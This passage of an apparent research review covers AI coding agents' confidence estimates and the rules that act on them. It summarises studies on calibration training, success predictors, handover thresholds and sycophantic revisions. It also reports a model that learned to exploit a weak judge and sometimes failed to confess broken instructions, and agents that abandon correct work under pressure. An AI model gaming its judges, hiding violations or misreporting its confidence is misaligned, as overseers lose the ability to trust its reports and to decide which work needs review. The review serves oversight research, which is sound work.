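For offline training, Hathidara recorded one run per game by the untrained agent and cut the runs into about 1,000 examples for each environment. Each example was the history up to some step, from which the model had to produce the next action and a confidence. It earned rewards for matching the recorded action, for writing the confidence in the required format, and for accuracy. The model never acted on its own outputs, so it was learning to forecast recorded runs.

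| Environment | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained | AUROC from step number and output length alone | AUROC, trained, after removing the effect of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In ALFWorld and TextWorld, a regression that used only the step number and output length did better than the trained confidence. Some of the training's effect remains after correcting for both, since the same correction left the untrained model's confidence near chance. The WebShop result is the best of the three but is based on only about 20 successful steps, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.77 to 0.91.

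The untrained figures also understate what the model could do. It often left out its confidence or wrote it in the wrong format, and Hathidara counted every such case as 0.5. In the steps where it stated a confidence properly, its AUROC was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. So part of the improvement from near chance came from following the format better.

The exact form of the reward had little effect on ranking. In a comparison on WebShop, six rewards, including one based on |c − Y|, produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88. The |c − Y| reward favours extreme estimates, but they can still be in the right order. The training method made more difference. With the same reward, GRPO reached 0.61 and 0.68 in two runs, while a variant that compares each attempt with the average of the others reached 0.80 and 0.88.

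### Training a live agent

In the online version, the agent learned from its own attempts in ALFWorld over 120 rounds, each with six attempts at four tasks. Hathidara compared four variants of the confidence reward with the untrained agent and with a control rewarded for writing its confidence estimate properly but not for the estimate's accuracy.

| Measure | Untrained | Format reward only | Four confidence rewards |
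|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| Mean confidence, all steps | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.08–0.16 |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59–0.66 |

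The large fall in ECE mostly reflects a lower average estimate, as Hathidara acknowledges. Only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts ran longer. An agent that estimated 5% at every step would have had a Brier score of about 0.05, as good as the trained agents' scores. In the first three steps of each attempt, the share belonging to successful attempts was about 20%. The trained agents scored 0.14 to 0.16 on these early steps, at best slightly better than the 0.16 an agent would get by always estimating 20%.

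One of the rewards may have caused some of the remaining error. Every online run that rewarded accuracy also included a term to keep the estimates from collapsing to 0 or 1. In one variant, this term was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), where c is the stated estimate. The term is highest at 0.5, so the combined reward was no longer strictly proper. An agent whose chance of success is p maximizes its expected reward by stating (2p + 0.4) / 2.8, which is 18% when the true chance is 5%. The agent trained with this variant stated 16% on average and had an ECE of 0.115.

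Training improved the ranking of early steps more than the format reward alone did, mainly because the agent recognized hard tasks sooner. In a separate test where the untrained agent always chose its most likely output, it stated exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks. Training raised the first-step AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, even though the agent had not yet received any feedback from the environment at that step. For attempts at the same task, the first-step AUROC remained at chance. Over the first three steps, all four changes in within-task AUROC were negative, but none was significant, and only 7 to 13 tasks could be compared.

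An overseer could use such an agent to decide which tasks to withhold, but not which work to accept without review. After training, between 56% and 66% of the most confident tenth of early steps belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training but still far below the 90% required in the earlier examples.

Hathidara repeated the live experiment in two other environments, training the agent separately in each, so these runs test the training method, not whether a trained estimate transfers between environments. In TextWorld, the within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07. The control with only a format reward did about as well, so the confidence reward may not have caused the gain. In WebShop, the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts, too few to measure the effect. In ALFWorld, a 14-billion-parameter model's pooled AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could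 be chance.

### Predicting success from the trajectory

A separate predictor does not need the agent to state anything. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues fitted one to the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to each token, a word or part of a word, as it generated its actions. They summarized each run with 48 features in four groups:

- how the probabilities change from one step to the next;
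- how much they vary within a step;
- their values in the first and last steps;
- the number of steps and their length.

A logistic regression then weights each feature, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of success. One version keeps only the features that help most. The researchers chose this simple model because labelled runs are expensive. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, it had lower and steadier error than neural networks when trained on 100 to 400 runs.

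The training data came from eight benchmarks of factual questions, hard reasoning problems and general assistant tasks. The agents wrote Python code to call their tools, but their task was to answer questions, not to produce software. Another language model graded most of the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts on 90% to 95% of a checked subset.

How much the predictor improved on the agents' stated confidence varied by benchmark. The AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.75 on SimpleQA and from 0.59 to 0.71 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64 while the ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.03, so almost all of the improvement there came from correcting the average estimate.

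The predictor's output is no longer a self-estimate, because neither the agent nor another instance of its model states it. Whoever fits the regression decides how much weight each signal gets, so an agent can't raise its score just by stating a higher number. However, the predictor needs token probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues could test only models that provide them.

They also fitted the predictor on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to another. The figures below are for the version that selects features.

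| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE | ECE if fitted on the target | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The predictor transferred without loss between two sets of factual questions. When it was transferred from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, to Humanity's Last Exam, it kept its modest ranking ability but lost its calibration, which an overseer could restore with outcomes from the new tasks. Both calibration and ranking deteriorated in the transfer from SimpleQA to GPQA, and recalibration would not restore the ranking. Fitting the predictor on seven benchmarks at once gave better results on the eighth, GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that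 involve tools. Its ECE was 0.12, slightly better than the 0.14 from fitting on GAIA itself, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.65 against 0.69.

### Trained predictors for coding agents

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) compared these 48 features with the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before choosing each token. They took the activations from the final layer at the end of each action, averaged them over the run, compressed the result to 64 numbers and fitted a logistic regression. The tasks were short exercises in which an agent could take up to ten turns to run shell commands, query a database or write a Python function. The table gives the results for the largest of the three models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

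| Task | Success rate | AUROC, token-probability features | AUROC, internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 34% | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Database queries | 71% | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Python functions | 51% | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The activations gave a better ranking in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Under the idealized assumptions used earlier, the database result would let about a third of the outputs skip review if an undetected error costs ten times as much as a review. But each model attempted each task only once, so the predictor may mainly detect easy tasks. Mammen and colleagues also did not compare it with the agents' stated confidence. Only a model's developer, or someone running an open-weight model, can read its activations.

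For full software tasks, the best evidence comes from a separate language model trained to score finished runs. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) collected up to 100,000 trajectories from coding agents and labelled each one by running tests. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to output "yes" or "no" for a complete trajectory, and used the probability of "yes" relative to that of "no" as the score. They tested the model on two agents, each run 32 times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The AUROC was 0.81 and the ECE 0.08 for Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which solved 52% of the tasks, compared with 0.76 and 0.12 for Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solved 67%.

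These AUROCs pool attempts at different tasks, but the experiment also shows that the scores can help distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 attempts raised the share of solved tasks to 62% for Flash and 71% for Max. A predictor that tracked only task difficulty would have given all 32 attempts the same score, so choosing by score would not have helped. Still, under the same assumptions as before, only about 7% of Flash's patches and 11% of Max's could skip review.

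The calibration depended heavily on the training data. A version trained on only 500 examples had an ECE of 0.48, about seven times that of the version trained on 100,000. Shum and colleagues also kept the amount of data fixed and changed the mix of outcomes. The ECE for Max was 0.12 with two successes for every failure and 0.54 with eight failures for every success, although the AUROC fell only from 0.76 to 0.74. A model trained mostly on failures probably gives low estimates of success, while Max succeeds on two tasks out of three. *SWE-Critix*, by Hu and Chong (2026), trains a verifier that also explains its verdict, which gives a reviewer something to check.

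Developers can also train the agent to produce better evidence about its patch instead of a numerical estimate. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, an agent writes both a patch and a test. Software then creates faulty variants of the patch and measures how many the test catches. The agent's reward rises with the number of variants caught, falls by 0.5 if the test accepts a wrong patch, and falls by 0.25 if it rejects a correct one. A correct patch always receives a higher total reward than an incorrect one, so the agent cannot gain by writing a bad patch that its own test rejects.

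On a fixed collection of patches, the trained agent's tests rejected 87% of the wrong ones, up from 73% before this stage of training. The other 12.6% passed. Training that rewarded only correct patches produced about a third of the gain. If every correct patch also passed, then passing tests of this strength would raise a patch's chance of being correct from 35% to 81%. The share of accepted patches that were correct also rose on three other benchmarks, so the improvement extended beyond tasks like those used in training.

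### Rewarding honest reports separately

Training with a scoring rule requires labels that show whether the work was correct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how a version of GPT-5 Thinking was trained without such labels to report its own failures. After the model gives its main answer, it is asked for a "confession", a second output that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the honesty and completeness of this report. The score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting that it cheated on a test does not reduce the model's reward.

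The method depends on the assumption that a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a false one that convinces the judge. OpenAI tested this by training the model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, and their true accuracy fell. The same judge scored its confessions, but these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations.

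Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. If this is a share of all cases, as OpenAI's definition suggests, the model failed to confess to a larger share of its violations. For example, if it broke an instruction in half the cases, it failed to confess to 8.8% of its violations.

Confessions are better at revealing misbehavior that a model is aware of than mistakes it has not noticed. According to OpenAI, almost all failures to confess occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize that it had made a mistake. Similarly, a coding agent that has unknowingly misread a bug report would honestly describe its faulty patch as correct. The evaluations also covered compliance with instructions, not whether patches passed hidden tests, and the confessions do not include a probability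 of success that an overseer could compare with a threshold.

Yang and colleagues warn that training that credits unchecked claims may reinforce false reports, so the judge needs access to the record of the work. Later training on accepted patches could inflate estimates, and it could also discourage confessions if overseers reject patches because of what the agent confesses.

### When the tasks or the model change

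The experiments on new tasks suggest that ranking ability usually carries over better than calibration. Damani and colleagues found this after training on HotpotQA, and Zhang and colleagues found it between MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Both found cases where the ranking got worse. Most of the tasks were questions with short answers, so the results provide little guidance on how an estimate trained on one team's code would perform on another's.

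There is less evidence about new model versions. Mammen and colleagues fitted a separate predictor for each model, and these predictors would be especially hard to reuse because the same position in two models' activations may not represent the same thing. Shum and colleagues trained their judge on runs from both Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4. It reads text, so an overseer can apply it to any agent, but its calibration differed between the two Qwen agents in their tests. If a new version succeeds more often, an old predictor's estimates would also be too low unless they rose to reflect the improvement.

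Hathidara's offline experiment shows that further training can ruin a signal based on token probabilities. Before training, lower entropy (the agent's average uncertainty over its next token) predicted success, with an AUROC of 0.67 in TextWorld and 0.81 in WebShop. During training, entropy fell to about a sixth of its original level and the AUROCs fell to 0.40 and 0.43, so treating low entropy as a sign of success would have ranked failures above successes more often than not. This training rewarded the agent for matching recorded actions and for accurate confidence, so training purely for task success might have a different effect.

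Damani and colleagues trained a model for correctness alone, and its stated confidence ended up no better than a constant estimate of 100%. This is the closest evidence on whether stated confidence stays accurate after a developer stops rewarding it, but that model had never been trained in calibration. Hathidara kept the confidence reward throughout the online training, so those results don't show what would happen if a developer removed it. A direct test would train an agent to give accurate estimates, continue training with a reward for task success alone, and remeasure the AUROC and ECE at intervals.

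A predictor can also fail when a developer uses it as the reward for further training. Shum and colleagues compared two judges that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts but differed by 0.095 in AUROC. An agent trained with the judge with the higher AUROC improved steadily, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

*E-valuator* (2025) notes that scores from such judges come with no guarantee about the errors of decisions based on them. It offers a statistical method to limit one kind of error, flagging successful runs as failures. That limit does not apply to the opposite error, accepting a failed patch, which matters more to an overseer who skips reviews.

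## Tests of rules that act on the estimates

An estimate changes the outcome only when a person or program acts on it. A rule for acting on it needs a signal, a threshold, and somewhere to send cases that fall below the threshold. The table lists four rules that researchers have tested. Only the last two use a probability that the agent itself states.

| Rule | Signal | Threshold | What happens below it | Baseline |
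|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act or hand over | Accuracy figure supplied in the prompt | 75%, if an error costs four times as much as a handover | A person decides | Same model, not told the costs |
| Hand over midway | Token probabilities | 50% | A larger model does the task | Handing over after the small model finishes |
| Keep or fix challenged work | Stated confidence in each claim about the work | 50% | The agent changes the work | Agent with no record of its confidence |
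| Skip a self-check | Stated confidence in the work as a whole | 90% | The agent lists and rates its claims | No self-check, or one on every turn |

### Acting or handing over when the costs are known

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the cost threshold used earlier, also tested whether models apply such a threshold. Eight models made yes-or-no predictions about recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person, though no person received the cases.

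The researchers fitted a line to each model's handover rate at different levels of accuracy. The model's implicit threshold was the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. The last column below gives the cost ratio for which that threshold would be correct, calculated as 1 / (1 − threshold).

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching ratio of error cost to handover cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
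| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The prompts in these runs did not mention costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong. But an overseer who lets the agent choose its threshold also accepts the cost ratio that threshold implies, and switching models can multiply that ratio by five. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

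DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. They removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, measured how often the model handed over, and found which accuracy figure had earlier produced the same rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some content-moderation cases. This method relies on the assumption that a model hands over for the same reasons with and without the figure, so the inferred estimates are weaker evidence than stated ones.

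In further runs, the prompt set the penalty for a wrong answer at four times the penalty for a handover, which makes 75% the right threshold. The table shows how often two models chose the option with the lower penalty.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| Extra reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 87% |

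Stating the costs helped Qwen only when it could also reason at length. The percentages are shares of decisions and don't reflect what each decision costs, so two models with the same score could differ in cost. With this cost ratio, acting on a case with 70% accuracy costs 1.2 times as much as handing it over, while acting on one with 50% accuracy costs twice as much.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers used worked answers to train Qwen3.5-9B to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of handing over. The model then chose correctly in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, including one it was not trained on. When the prompt omitted the accuracy figure, the model generated its own, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. Its decisions were still right about 84% of the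 time, because almost any estimate leads to the same choice at very high or very low cost ratios. At a ratio of four, its decisions were right only 48% to 68% of the time.

The arithmetic is easy to teach, and an overseer could do it in one line of code, but a coding agent lacks the accuracy figure. Leaving the comparison to ordinary software also guards against a model that does not act on its own estimate. In the contracting experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models' choices followed their estimates, but *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) found that models betting on future events at given market odds often bet against beliefs they had stated with high confidence.

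### Handing over to a stronger model partway through

A team can also send doubtful cases to a stronger model instead of a person. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a small model should do this while it is still writing its answer. Let b be the current probability that the answer will be right, q the larger model's success rate, γ the cost of handing over, κ the cost of each token and L the cost of a wrong answer. With T − t tokens left to write, finishing costs (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L on average and handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L. Handing over is cheaper when

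b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

Once the answer is finished, the last term is zero. The threshold is then the same as for a human review if the recipient never fails (q = 1), and lower if the recipient can fail. If the larger model succeeds 81% of the time and handing over is a tenth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.71, compared with 0.9 for a recipient that never fails.

This comparison does not account for the chance that the next few tokens will make the outcome clearer. In a simulation where 60% of the small model's answers were right, the formula's threshold started at 0.83, so the rule handed over most cases at the first token. Overall, it handed over 68% of cases and reached 93.4% accuracy. A rule that also accounted for the value of waiting handed over 40%, reached 96.0% accuracy, and cost less.

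Shaikh then tested a simpler rule, with a constant threshold, on real models. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder wrote short Python functions for 257 tasks and could hand a task over to the 7-billion-parameter version. The rule used a logistic regression's prediction of success, based on three running averages of the small model's token probabilities, rather than an estimate the model stated. The prediction's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of the answer to 0.76 at the end.

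The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the larger one 80.9%. With a threshold of 0.5, the small model handed 37% of tasks to the larger one, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. Letting the small model finish every answer and then handing over the least promising ones raised this to 75%, but used about 40% more tokens. If a random 37% of tasks were handed over, the pair would be expected to solve about 69%, so the signal added five or six percentage points.

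The midway rule used 0.98 times as many tokens as the small model alone, but it cost more because some of those tokens came from the larger model, which charges more per token. If cost per token is proportional to model size and the abandoned answers were of average length, the midway rule cost roughly 1.9 times as much as the small model alone, and handing over at the end roughly 2.9 times. The midway rule was still the cheaper of the two, but Shaikh picked the thresholds for this comparison on the same 257 tasks and tested only one pair of models on one benchmark.

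Both models failed the same 43 tasks (17%), so no rule for passing work between them could have prevented those failures. The pair still got a quarter of the tasks wrong at this setting, so the rule reduced computing costs but did not make it safe to skip human review. Confident errors are especially harmful to such a rule. In the simulation, when Shaikh gave 30% of the failures the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of cases handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, so an overseer who watched only that rate would have thought the small model was improving.

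### Trying a doubtful step again

An agent can also redo its own work when its confidence is low. In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues had agents resample a step whenever an uncertainty score, computed from signals that the model's API returns, was high. On software tasks from SWE-Rebench, the share solved in a single attempt rose by up to 15.6 percentage points across GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and runs took 1.2 to 3.0 times as long. The average uncertainty of a run fell by 6% to 20%, but replacing the steps with the highest scores could lower the average even if the new steps were no better. As with the restarts in web research, some of the gain in tasks solved may come from the extra attempts.

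A rule can also improve an agent's results without making its estimates more accurate. AUQ ("agentic uncertainty quantification"), which did worse than restarting in the comparison by Li and colleagues, makes an agent stop and reflect when its confidence drops. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang and colleagues point out that in AUQ's own results for seven methods on the simulated shop WebShop, the scores for confidence at the end of the run lie within 0.05 of each other, and the methods with more successes do not consistently score higher. They add that this does not count against using uncertainty to control the agent, because that use has to be judged by how many tasks the agent completes.

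### Confidence in one requirement and in a whole patch

An overseer can ask for an agent's confidence about a single requirement instead of a whole patch. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), Gemini models submitted patches and then received a complaint about one requirement, which hidden tests showed to be either met or broken. For every model, confidence in the challenged requirement had a much lower (better) Brier score than confidence in the whole patch, though the paper does not give the scores.

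Multiplying probabilities could by itself produce such a difference, as in the earlier example of a run with twenty steps. If a patch has a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements, its chance of meeting all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To have a 90% chance of meeting all ten, it would need about a 99% chance of meeting each one.

Suppose an agent answers 95% to every question, whether about a requirement or a patch. Its Brier score would be 0.05 for requirements and 0.36 for patches, but its AUROC would be 0.5 for both. A lower Brier score for single requirements therefore does not by itself show that an agent can find its own faults. An AUROC for the requirements would be better evidence.

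People also have trouble combining such estimates. In an experiment described in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), participants' estimates for single cells were inconsistent with their estimates for whole spreadsheets. An error rate of 12.5% per formula cell would give one of the spreadsheets a 99.6% chance of at least one error, far above both the participants' estimates and the actual error rates. Multiplying estimates for the parts can therefore make the whole look much worse than it is.

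Bui gives Brier scores by model for 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The standard agent rated its answer as a whole. With the new method, the agent listed two to four claims its answer depended on, rechecked the least certain one, and multiplied its confidence in each claim to get an overall estimate. The last column shows the Brier score for a constant estimate equal to the success rate with the new method.

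| Gemini model | Correct answers, standard | Correct answers, with claims | Brier score, standard | Brier score, with claims | Brier score, constant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 9% | 14% | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 3.5 Flash | 31% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 3.8 Flash | 33% | 38% | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 4.0 Argon | 46% | 47% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

All four models improved but still did worse than the constant. The instructions directly lowered the estimates, because they had the models multiply probabilities and forbade any figure above 80% if a single claim was below 85%. Some of the improvement therefore came only from correcting the average estimate.

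### Keeping or fixing work after a complaint

Bui mainly aimed to stop agents from abandoning correct work when a user objects. Before reading the user's reply, the agent lists its claims about the work, with a probability and the evidence for each. If the reply names no specific fault, the agent keeps every claim it had rated at 50% or more and asks the user which case failed. If the reply does name one, the agent checks it and changes the work only if its confidence drops below 50%.

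In a test on finished patches, the user told the agent only that the work was wrong. The standard agent's confidence fell about as much for requirements it had met as for those it had not, and it reversed its verdict on 12.2% of the requirements it had correctly judged to be met. With the recorded claims, it did so in one of 6,130 cases, which follows almost directly from the rule that it should stand by anything it had rated at 50% or more.

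Bui tested a stricter version of this rule, in which the agent kept every claim rated at 75% or more, whatever the user replied. The test measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct work the agent kept and the share of real faults it fixed. For the four models tested, this score fell from between 0.56 and 0.77 to 0.50, the same as an agent that ignored all feedback would get. The agents must have rated their claims about nearly all the broken requirements above the cut-off, so an overseer who skipped reviews of anything above 75% would have missed the same faults.

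The experiment with hidden tests shows the gains and losses more fully. Each agent submitted a patch for a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, and then received one complaint. The version in the table recorded claims and probabilities without evidence.

| Gemini model | Met requirements broken after a mistaken complaint | Valid bug reports that led to no edit | Tasks passed | Tasks passed with self-review only |
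|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21% → 9% | 55% → 45% | 4% → 6% | 3% |
| 3.5 Flash | 17% → 4% | 0% → 14% | 28% → 39% | 38% |
| 3.6 Flash | 9% → 4% | 0% → 17% | 41% → 39% | 33% |
| 3.8 Flash | 17% → 0% | 17% → 40% | 14% → 25% | 25% |

All four agents broke less working code, but three of them also ignored more real bugs. The two largest gains in tasks passed were within about one percentage point of what the agents achieved by reviewing their own work before replying, without stating any probabilities. At least about half of each gain was present before the complaint arrived. With 3.8 Flash, for example, 9% of the patches in the group with recorded claims already passed, against 2% in the standard group. The stated probabilities may therefore have contributed little. The users were simulated, and all the agents used Gemini models.

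### Letting high confidence skip a check

Another of Bui's rules is the closest to how an overseer would use an estimate. At the end of each turn, the agent stated how confident it was that its work so far was correct and complete. If its confidence was below 90%, it wrote the list of claims before reading the user's reply. Otherwise it skipped the list. The replies mixed valid bug reports with mistaken complaints. The figures pool results from four models, each run on 20 tasks.

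| Measure | No list | List on every turn | List only below 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 44% | 28% | 36% |
| Valid corrections made | 56% | 39% | 46% |
| Correct work broken | 13% | 12% | 11% |
| Extra tokens for the list, per task | 0 | 17,527 | 2,702 |

Bui emphasises that the rule saved 85% of the tokens and, with 3.8 Flash, raised the share of valid corrections from 52% to 74%. Across all four models, however, agents with no list passed the most tasks and made the most valid corrections. Skipping the list helped partly because the list did harm, so skipping it at random might have helped too. The experiment therefore does not show that work with confidence above 90% needed less checking.

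### What an estimate costs compared with other checks

Estimates use few tokens even compared with other automatic checks. In the same experiment, one variant asked for a single confidence figure after the user's reply, which added 423 tokens per task. Sampling three responses and taking the majority added 4,236. The full list of claims used about 40 times as many tokens as the single figure.

The estimates are worthwhile for an overseer only if they cost less than the reviews they save. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, a standard review by a second instance cost $0.23 per patch. Under the idealized assumptions used earlier, estimates with an AUROC of 0.85 save 28% of total review costs when 80% of patches are correct, so they pay for themselves once a human review costs more than about $0.80. When 35% of patches are correct, they save 2%, and the break-even cost of a human review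 rises to about $11.50. With an AUROC of 0.58 and 35% of patches correct, they save nothing.

Running tests takes machine time instead of tokens, and the amount depends on the project. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes large organisations whose builds and tests are too slow or too incomplete to run in full on every change, and which were short of reviewers even before agents added to the work. Relying on an agent's estimate is most tempting in these organisations, because full testing and human review are hardest there. But Jarmak recommends that an agent's own report should only mark an attempt as ready for checking, and that work should count as complete only on independent evidence. Under that policy, an overestimate can lead to a wasted check but cannot put a faulty patch into the product.

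### When a person sees the number

None of these experiments was a field trial in which a coding agent's estimate of its own success decided which changes people reviewed. The handovers went to another model or to nobody, and the users who complained were simulated. The experiments therefore don't show how a developer would respond to an agent that gives itself a 90% chance of success.

A misleading estimate can be expensive even if someone reviews every patch, because reviewers may catch fewer faults when the estimate is high. Suppose that 65 of 100 patches are faulty and that 72% of those carry an estimate of 70% or more, the share that Kaddour and colleagues found with their standard prompt. The reviewer then sees about 47 faulty patches with high estimates. If the reviewer normally catches 80% of faults but only 60% when the estimate is high (both rates are invented), about nine more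 faults get through. If each of those faults costs ten times as much as a review, together they cost nearly as much as reviewing all 100 patches.

A team could measure the effect by planting known faults in some patches, showing the estimate to a random half of the reviewers, and comparing how many faults the two groups find and how long they take. Testing the skipping rule would also require the random checks of accepted patches described earlier and enough time for faults to appear.
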